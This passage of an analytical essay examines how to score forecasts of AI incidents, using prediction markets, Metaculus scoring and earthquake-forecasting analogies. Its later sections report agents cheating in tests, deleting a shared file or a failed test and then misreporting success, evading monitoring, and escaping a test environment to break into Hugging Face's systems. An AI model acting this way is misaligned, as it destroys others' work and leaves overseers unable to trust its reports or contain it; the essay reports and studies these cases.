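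| Manifold | Mostly yes/no | Yearly, 2025–2030 | $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths, and others | 2025 deadlines have passed | Play-money profit |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Probability and likely dates | To 2050 | 50 deaths or $100 billion | None | None yet |
| MIT panel | One probability per risk | 2025–2030 | A million deaths, $100 billion or intangible impacts | None | None yet |

### Who decides whether it happened

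Several of these questions depend on one person's judgement. The creator of the Manifold market on $1 billion in losses counts only incidents that would not have happened without AI, and added in a comment that a year with only borderline events will resolve as N/A, which cancels the bets. Whether a forecast is scored therefore depends on the outcome. Suppose a trader gives a 10% probability to a clear incident, 20% to a borderline one and 70% to neither. The best forecast is then 10/80, or 12.5%, because the borderline cases will not be scored.

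The amount stolen from Binance was six times the market's threshold, but the theft qualifies only if the hackers needed the AI tool. A forecaster who gave 34% would score 1.77 bits higher than one who gave 10% if the market resolves yes, and 0.45 bits lower if it resolves no.

Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* had 13 open questions about smaller incidents, with prices from 33% to 77% in May 2025. The prices add up to about seven expected incidents, so these questions could provide more evidence than questions about billion-dollar disasters. But one trader objected to the requirement for direct and unambiguous proof that AI was to blame, predicting that the results "will say more about the resolver than the question". Another Manifold series covers how many people an AI disaster will kill, and its creator admits in *The curve of AI death* that they haven't worked out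 a rule for a pandemic that starts with an AI-designed pathogen.

Manifold's question *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* lists outside sources for its resolution, including the AI Incident Database and the MIT AI Incident Tracker. A yes resolution requires more than $100 million in damage during 2026, and the market put the probability at 25% in May. Using outside sources is an improvement, although the expert reviewers MIT tested often disagreed about severity.

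### One projection against one completed year

The hackathon projection can be scored only roughly for 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024, both from the AI Incident Database. The chart cites its source only by year, but the report's OECD data run to 2 February 2026, so the count probably dates from early 2026. A count taken now would probably be higher, because the database's editors keep adding older incidents.

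Two simple forecasts for 2025 can serve as references. The first repeats the 2024 count of 233 incidents. The second repeats the 56% growth from 149 incidents in 2023 to 233 in 2024, which gives 364, almost exactly the actual count.

If all three forecasts are Poisson rates, the projection's information gain over last year's count is

$$362\log_2\frac{302}{233}-1.443\,(302-233)=35.9\text{ bits}$$

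or 0.10 bits per incident. As a likelihood ratio, this is about 65 billion to one, which nobody should believe. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 302 has a standard deviation of 17, so the actual count was more than three standard deviations too high for the projection as well. The team knew that a Poisson distribution was too narrow and added extra variation to its simulations.

A fairer score gives each forecast a wider spread. Suppose the natural logarithm of the count follows a bell curve centred on the forecast, with the same standard deviation s for both forecasts. The gain of forecast A over forecast B is then

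$$G=\frac{\left[\ln(n/\lambda_B)\right]^2-\left[\ln(n/\lambda_A)\right]^2}{2s^2\ln 2}$$

The right value of s is unclear because the team published its interval for 2025 only as a band on a chart. Three other figures give some guidance. In tests on 2022 to 2024, the model's forecasts missed by 14% in a typical year. The interval for 2030 implies a spread of 21%. The team reports an average relative interval width of 1.682 for the three test years. If that means 168% of the central forecast, the spread is 46%, which is oddly wide for forecasts one year ahead.

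| Spread of each forecast | Gain over last year's count (233) | Gain over last year's growth (364) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson, about 6% | 35.9 ± 6.5 bits | −8.1 ± 4.7 bits |
| 14% | 6.3 ± 2.8 bits | −1.3 ± 2.0 bits |
| 21% | 2.6 ± 1.8 bits | −0.5 ± 1.3 bits |
| 46% | 0.5 ± 0.8 bits | −0.1 ± 0.6 bits |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, calculated assuming that the projection and its spread are right. A standard error can't be estimated from the results themselves, because the year's total, however many incidents it includes, is a single observation of a rate that changes over time.

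I would put most weight on the row for 21%.

It comes from an interval that the team published, while the 14% is based on three years that the team also used to tune the model. On that row, the projection beat last year's count by about 1.5 standard errors and roughly tied with last year's growth.

Even the forecast's advantage over the 2024 count is less impressive than it looks, because the team made the forecast late in 2025, using part of that year's data. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that by October the year's incidents had passed the 2024 total, so anyone reading the database could have ruled out that total as a forecast.

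The counts vary by source. TechRound (2026) gives 346 incidents for 2025, which would reduce the lead from 2.6 to 2.2 bits. For 2024, the team's data contain 215 incidents and the AI Index has 233, while The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025) reported 265. Using 265 as the reference reduces the lead over last year's count to 1.0 bit.

The team's tests on earlier years are no more decisive. They compared the model with a simple rule that multiplied the average of the previous three years by recent growth. With both sets of forecasts treated as Poisson rates, the model scored 0.3 bits below the rule in 2022 and 2.2 below it in 2023, then 11.9 above it in 2024. Its average gain over the rule is 3.1 bits a year, with a standard error of 4.4.

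Scoring the 2025 forecast properly would require the interval's numerical bounds, a dated copy of the database and a count made with the team's filters. Scoring the category forecasts would also require sorting the 2025 incidents into the same seven risks. TechRound reports that 179 of its 346 incidents involved deepfakes, whereas the team forecast 140 incidents for misuse and misinformation combined. This suggests that the forecast for those categories was much too low, although some deepfakes may belong in other categories.

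The 2026 count will be a better test because the team made that forecast before the year began. The team projected 438 incidents. Last year's count was 362, and repeating last year's growth would give 562.

### Twenty questions that nearly all resolve no

Yes/no questions about disasters provide much less evidence. Suppose two forecasters answer 20 independent questions, one giving 2% to each and the other 5%. The first forecaster gains log₂(0.98/0.95), or 0.045 bits, over the second on each question that resolves no. If all 20 resolve no, the total is 0.90 bits, a likelihood ratio of less than 2 to 1. The first forecaster loses 1.32 bits to the second on any question that resolves yes.

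| Questions that resolve yes | Gain of the 2% forecaster | Probability if 2% is right | Probability if 5% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 bits | 67% | 36% |
| 1 | −0.47 bits | 27% | 38% |
| 2 or more | −1.84 bits or less | 6% | 26% |

If the true probability is 5%, a forecaster who says 2% will still outscore one who says 5% more than a third of the time. It would take 97 questions in a row resolving no to favour the 2% forecaster by 20 to 1, and a forecaster who had said 0% every time would then score higher than both.

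Real forecasters can disagree by much more than this. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) published six members' probabilities for an AI catastrophe, which ranged from 1% to 40%. The 40% forecast would score 5.3 bits higher than the 1% forecast if the catastrophe happened, but only 0.72 bits lower if it didn't.

On the two resolved Metaculus questions, the final community forecasts gained only 0.045 bits in total over a forecaster who gave 2% to each. Those forecasts were also made when little time remained for a disaster. A grader should use the probabilities from a date fixed in advance. Metaculus set such a date for each question, two days after it opened, but the final percentages don't show what the community forecast on those dates.

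### What the platforms publish

Metaculus already publishes something close to information gain. The baseline score in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* is the forecaster's log score minus that of a flat forecast, rescaled so that a perfect answer earns 100 points. For a yes/no question, the flat forecast is 50%, so 100 points equal one bit:

$$\text{baseline score}=100\,(1+\log_2 p)$$

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Metaculus averages this over the life of the question. On a question with five options, 100 points equal log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, so adding points across formats doesn't add up bits.

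A 50% forecast is a very weak reference for rare disasters. Metaculus concedes that this flat forecast is "pretty easy to beat". If all 20 questions resolve no, the 2% forecaster earns 1,942 points and the 5% forecaster earns 1,852. Both scores look excellent, and the 90-point difference corresponds to the 0.90 bits that separate the forecasts. The leaderboard described in *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores* adds up baseline scores across questions, so people can climb it by answering many questions that will almost certainly resolve no.

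Metaculus also publishes a peer score, which compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question. This is closer to an information gain over a competent forecaster. But the other forecasters differ from question to question, so an average peer score of 10 against strong forecasters may reflect more skill than 20 against weak ones. Manifold's traders earn play money instead, and their profits depend on their accuracy, how much they stake and when they trade.

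Leaderboard totals have no standard errors, but some of Metaculus's research reports uncertainty. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) compares teams of AI forecasting bots with a team of top human forecasters on the same questions. In the third quarter of 2024, the bots trailed by 11.3 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 21.8. In the next quarter they trailed by 8.9 points, and the interval included zero. The bots were clearly behind in the first two quarters of 2025. Incident forecasts could use the same format, but the intervals would be far less reliable with only a few questions resolving yes.

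The same analysis found that 38% of the winning bot makers in one tournament capped their probabilities, because one confident mistake can erase a season's gains. On rare incidents, such caps lower scores substantially. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.1% but never goes below 5% scores 1.45 bits less over 20 questions that resolve no than if they had forecast 0.1% each time.

### Scoring now or waiting

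Scoring forecasts now can reveal large errors quickly. The best evidence comes from a 2022 tournament on existential risk, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk...*. Four of the tournament's questions concerned AI progress, including when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts gave the actual outcome of that question a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Over the four questions, the superforecasters scored 6.0 bits lower than the experts, which is a likelihood ratio of 65 to 1 in the experts' favor if the questions were independent.

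The four misses weren't independent, since faster AI progress than expected would explain all of them. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions, but a ranking based only on the AI questions would have suggested a difference between them.

The tournament also gives a reason to distrust early scores on rare events. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. Their accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so we can't use it to decide whose warnings to believe.

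Rankings can also distort the forecasts. Honest forecasts maximize a forecaster's expected log score, but they may not maximize the chance of finishing first. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that each of the 20 questions has a 5% chance of yes. If they all report this honestly, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning. If one instead answers 0.1% to every question while the others stay honest, that forecaster wins whenever all 20 resolve no, which happens 36% of the time.

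If forecasts aren't recorded now, nobody will be able to reconstruct what people believed in 2026 or which definition they had in mind. Some forecasts give probabilities high enough to test within a few years. If the MIT panel's 18 risks were independent, a 10% chance for each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. The rough 16% from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts is much harder to test. If no qualifying event occurs by 2031, they will score only about 0.25 bits worse than someone who had ruled it out.

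Graders should therefore start recording and scoring forecasts now, but wait to publish rankings. In the meantime, they can publish each forecaster's total score so far, the number of questions that resolved yes, and the likelihood ratio between any two forecasters who disagree. After 20 questions without an incident, the ratio would favor the forecast of 2% over the forecast of 5% by 1.9 to 1, whereas a leaderboard would show only that the 2% forecaster was ahead.

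## Whether minor incidents can stand in for severe ones

When severe incidents are too rare to show which of two forecasters is better, a grader can also count milder ones. Similarly, seismologists routinely lower the magnitude threshold or test over a larger area, and either change can increase the sample from a handful of earthquakes to hundreds. For AI incidents, adding milder ones helps only if they have a known connection to the severe ones.

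### Larger regions and lower thresholds

A single region has few earthquakes large enough to matter. *Likelihood- and residual-based evaluation of medium-term earthquake forecast models for California* (2014) compared seven models over the 40 months from June 2009 to September 2012, when California had 23 earthquakes above the study's threshold, about seven a year. The models whose forecasts varied most with time and magnitude beat simpler baselines by a statistically significant margin. But one of the two significance tests was a paired t-test, which often finds differences between equally good forecasts. Also, no model captured what happened during an earthquake sequence.

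In *Critical questions about CSEP, in the spirit of Dave, Yan, and Ilya*, Schoenberg and Schorlemmer argue for testing worldwide, because only the whole globe supplies enough large earthquakes. The global test that included GEAR1 had 209 of them in two years. But most CSEP models are for a single region, and few of these have global versions.

AI incident databases already collect reports from all over the world, so graders can't get more incidents by covering a larger region. AI incidents in different countries are also less independent than earthquakes are. An earthquake in Chile has little to do with one in Japan, but people in both countries may be using the same faulty model. The remaining way to get more incidents is to lower the severity threshold.

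For earthquakes, the tenfold rise in numbers with each one-unit drop in magnitude justifies this step. Seismologists call this pattern the Gutenberg–Richter law. If N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more, then

$$\log_{10}N=a-bM$$

where a depends on the region and b is usually close to 1. The law has to be fairly exact to be useful. Changing b from 0.9 to 1.1 changes the expected number of earthquakes two units above the threshold by a factor of 2.5.

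Suppose the five incidents in the invented year were all severe, and 45 minor ones also occurred. If the share of incidents that are severe is always one in ten, forecaster A, who predicts six severe incidents, implicitly predicts 60 in total, and forecaster B, who predicts two, implicitly predicts 20. Scoring these totals against all 50 incidents raises A's information gain over B from 2.15 bits to 21.5, a likelihood ratio of about 3 million to 1.

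That result depends entirely on knowing the one-in-ten share beforehand.

| Evidence | 95% interval for the mean number of severe incidents a year |
|---|---|
| Five severe incidents alone | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 50 incidents, with the severe share known to be 10% | 3.7 to 6.6 |
| 50 incidents, with the severe share estimated from the same record | 1.7 to 10.9 |

The range in the last row is hardly narrower than the one in the first, and even that improvement comes from treating the total of 50 as exact. If nothing connects the two rates, the 45 minor incidents provide no information about the rate of severe ones. Seismologists can use small earthquakes as evidence about large ones because they learned the relation between size and frequency from far more data than any single test contains.

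### What the log score rewards

A forecaster can also predict small events well and large ones poorly. Schorlemmer helped design the original California contest, but he and Schoenberg now criticise its main score, the log-likelihood, because it gives a model as much credit for anticipating a magnitude 3 earthquake as for anticipating a magnitude 7.

Suppose forecasts A and B have the same expected total number of incidents. A's rates were 1.2 times B's where the 45 minor incidents happened and half of B's where the five severe ones happened. Relative to B, A gains 11.8 bits on the minor incidents and loses 5 on the severe ones. A's overall likelihood is therefore about 114 times B's, although B gave better warning of every severe incident.

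Schoenberg and Schorlemmer see the same problem in ETAS, the standard aftershock model. It usually scores well, but most versions draw each earthquake's magnitude at random, regardless of what came before. Such a model can forecast where earthquakes of all sizes are likely, but not where large ones are unusually common relative to small ones. For the largest earthquakes, they consider most versions barely better than assuming a constant rate. They cite synthetic tests in which ETAS forecast about 20% of the largest events. They know of no case where CSEP results have influenced the fault-based parts of official hazard models, which account for most of the estimated hazard.

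Their proposed alternative is a ratio:

$$Q=\frac{\text{mean forecast rate at the largest 5\% of events}}{\text{mean forecast rate over all places, times and magnitudes}}$$

A uniform forecast has a Q of about 1, and a higher Q means the forecaster concentrated the rate where large events happened. Q measures only this concentration, so the N-test is recommended for checking that the competing models have similar, realistic totals.

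Q requires even more events than the log score. Five per cent of the 23 Californian earthquakes is about one. At five incidents a year, a record of AI incidents would take twenty years to include five in the top five per cent.

Q also rewards exaggeration. Suppose severe incidents have a 60% chance of being misuse, 30% of being malfunctions and 10% of being unsanctioned actions, and the three categories count as equally large. A forecaster who reports these shares has an expected Q of 1.38. One who puts everything on misuse has an expected Q of 1.8, because Q has no special penalty for an event in a cell with a rate of zero. Q would therefore be a poor basis for a contest, though it may be useful for describing models that weren't designed to maximise it.

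Schoenberg and Schorlemmer also suggest weighting earthquakes by energy or potential damage. This is safe if the grader fixes a weight w_c for each severity cell in advance and applies it to the whole Poisson score for that cell, including the charge for predicted events:

$$\sum_c w_c\left(n_c\log_2\lambda_c-1.443\,\lambda_c\right)$$

Forecasters then still do best by reporting the rates they believe. Weighting only the events that occurred would bring back the forecaster's dilemma.

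Weighting incidents by severity loses most of the advantage of counting minor ones. If the score differences vary equally from event to event, a weighted sample is worth (Σw)²/Σw² unweighted events. The 50 incidents are therefore worth about 17 when each severe incident counts ten times as much as a minor one, and six when it counts a hundred times as much. The two authors still think the log-likelihood is probably the best of the established overall measures.

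### Looking for a size law

A grader who uses minor incidents to estimate how often severe ones occur needs evidence that the ratio between the two is stable. No one seems to have established such a ratio for AI incidents, and the share of incidents that are severe differs widely across the available records.

| Record | Most serious group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database to October 2021, reliability failures only | Deaths or injuries | 29 of 72 (40%) |
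| Public posts about misbehaving AI agents | Irreversible or critical harm | 121 of 3,607 (3.4%) |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker, June 2026 | Highest rating for direct financial harm | 10 of 1,498 (0.7%) |

The first row is from *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025), the second from Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, and the third from *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026). The three records define serious harm differently, so their shares needn't match. But a grader's figure for the severe share could be up to 60 times as high with one record as with another.

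Part of the difference comes from which incidents people report. Abraham and colleagues warn that the AI Incident Database under-represents minor events and over-represents high-profile ones. It is hard to believe that two in five AI failures really kill or injure someone. If reporters start covering more minor failures, the share of severe incidents will fall even if the systems don't change.

The public posts give a similar reason for caution. They include 1,468 negligible incidents, 1,373 minor, 618 significant and 121 severe, so the counts fall by factors of 1.07, 2.2 and 5.1 from one level to the next. A seismologist would suspect that a catalogue this flat at the small end was missing events, and people probably don't post about most failures that do them no harm. However, an AI model assigned the severity labels, and the distance between "minor" and "significant" may not equal the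 distance between "significant" and "severe". Giudici and colleagues make the same point about MIT's ratings, which rank incidents without measuring how much worse one is than another. Estimating a slope like b requires a physical or monetary scale, such as deaths or dollars.

*RiskNet* (2026) groups news reports into 54,386 AI incidents, with an average of 4.87 reports each. Most incidents get little coverage and a few get a great deal, and the upper tail of the distribution of reports per incident roughly follows a power law with an exponent of 2.53. A grader could use this to forecast how many incidents will become major news stories, but coverage doesn't directly measure harm, because a harmless but embarrassing chatbot reply can attract more reports than a costly fraud.

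### Near misses

Near misses may be a better substitute than minor harms because some near misses have the same causes as severe incidents. The Philadelphia police marked Claude's false tip as spam, but a tip that led officers to an innocent person could have started the same way.

The expected number of severe incidents equals the number of near misses and severe incidents combined, multiplied by the probability that the last safeguard fails. If there are 100 such cases a year and the safeguard fails in one of 50, an average of two a year will be severe. If it fails in one of 500, the average will be one every five years. We can't tell from the near misses which failure rate is right, because by definition the safeguard held in all of them.

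The numbers of minor and severe incidents can move in opposite directions. A company that improves its monitoring will record more near misses and probably suffer fewer disasters. A forecaster who correctly predicted the rise in near misses might still have been wrong about the risk of disasters.

Existing databases don't isolate near misses either. The AI Incident Database counts near harms together with actual ones, and the OECD's hazards include officials' warnings, which are not near misses. A usable count would need a narrower rule, such as including only cases where an AI system took an unauthorised action that a person or another system stopped before it caused harm.

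### Misbehaviour in tests

Tests can produce as many events as a grader wants. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests that reports how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 simulated environments, and each variant runs five times, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

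The rates for the 20 models range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These differences are large enough that a grader could easily rank forecasts of how a new model will score. The lowest rates are less certain than the number of runs suggests. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8%, so replacing one scenario could change its rate a lot.

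Measured rates also depend heavily on the method. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) lists three audits that found cheating rates of 0.3%, 3.4% and 37.1% on cybersecurity tasks. These rates differ partly because the audits used different denominators. In the paper's own experiment, stricter instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. NIST, the US standards agency, presents its figures as what its detection tool found, not as absolute rates for a model. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

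Similar behaviour occurs in real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success each appeared in about 2% of sessions. One agent deleted a software test that it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests.

There is also some evidence that cheating in tests can lead to something worse. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports this incident and an August study by Anthropic, in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. Cawley (2026), in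 *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the general argument that a model that cheats when little is at stake is a warning for higher-stakes settings.

None of this shows how many minor incidents occur for each severe one. Suppose people give a model a million tasks a day and it cheats on 0.8% of them, or about 2.9 million times a year. If one case of cheating in a million causes a severe incident, there will be about three severe incidents a year. If one in a hundred million does, there will be about one every 34 years. The rate may also change as models improve. AISI warns that the harm could grow even if models cheat no more often, because more capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

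### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) present the closest thing to a Gutenberg–Richter law for AI. They wanted to predict behaviour too rare to appear in tests but likely to appear once a model has received many more queries.

For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. They do this by sampling many answers or by using the probabilities that the model assigns to words. They convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

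$$\ln P(\text{score}>\psi)=a\psi+b$$

If the line continues, one query in n should score above −(ln n + b)/a. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, so the factor is two-thirds. Applying it again for each further tenfold increase gives a chance of about 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

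Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the most effective query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 would be to elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries in the smaller set was too low 72% of the time.

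A later study, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), also uses risk estimates for individual queries to forecast the worst case among unseen ones. Its test was less demanding. The researchers paraphrased 309 queries to produce 7,725, fitted on 30% of these, and checked the forecasts on the other 70%, a set only 2.3 times as large.

These methods extrapolate how often a behaviour occurs but do not estimate how much harm it does. Jones and colleagues can estimate the chance that a model will reveal how to make a poison, but a severe incident also requires someone who wants to use the instructions, obtains the materials and succeeds. Jones and colleagues also assume that future queries will resemble the test queries, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt. Their forecasts cover up to three orders of magnitude, while going from a thousand test queries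 to the billions that people send every day spans at least six.

### Which severe incidents resemble minor ones

Seismologists also disagree about pooling small and large events. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer note that large earthquakes may differ in kind, since they can rupture hundreds of kilometres of fault while small ones resemble points. If so, learning to forecast them could take centuries. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer think it more likely that the same laws apply at every size, in which case there are already plenty of data. They recall that Kagan and Jackson criticised colleagues who kept saying there were too few large earthquakes to reject a favoured theory.

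For AI, pooling minor and severe incidents is most convincing when the severity of a failure depends only on circumstances. A self-driving car that misjudges a gap may dent a bumper at low speed and kill someone at high speed. An AI agent that deletes the wrong folder may destroy holiday photos or a hospital's records. Deepfake frauds differ mainly in the amount stolen. In these cases, a forecaster who understands the minor incidents probably understands many of the severe ones. California's collision reports would be a good way to test this, because a grader could check whether the share of collisions that injure someone stays the same from year to year.

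Pooling is least convincing when severe incidents have different causes from minor ones. A state that uses AI to attack a power grid chooses its target deliberately, so the number of petty online frauds is little help in predicting an attack. A pathogen designed with AI may have no minor version. Loss of control over an AI system is a less clear case. Small unauthorised actions, like those in tests, could be early forms of it, but a system capable of causing a disaster might also be able to behave well in every test.

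Developers can break the connection between minor and severe incidents even where it once held. They fix failures that happen often, because those generate complaints and are easy to reproduce. The remaining severe incidents may then come from rare failures that never appeared in the minor incidents.

Minor incidents and test results can help forecasters without entering the score. One family of models in the 2009–2012 California test treats every earthquake as a possible precursor of larger ones. Its modellers use small earthquakes as inputs, and the testers score the forecasts on earthquakes above the threshold. An AI forecaster could likewise use cheating rates to predict severe incidents, and would gain bits only if those predictions were better than a rival's. Graders who also want to score minor incidents should publish a separate result for each severity level, and add the levels together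 only for kinds of harm where past records show a stable ratio between them.
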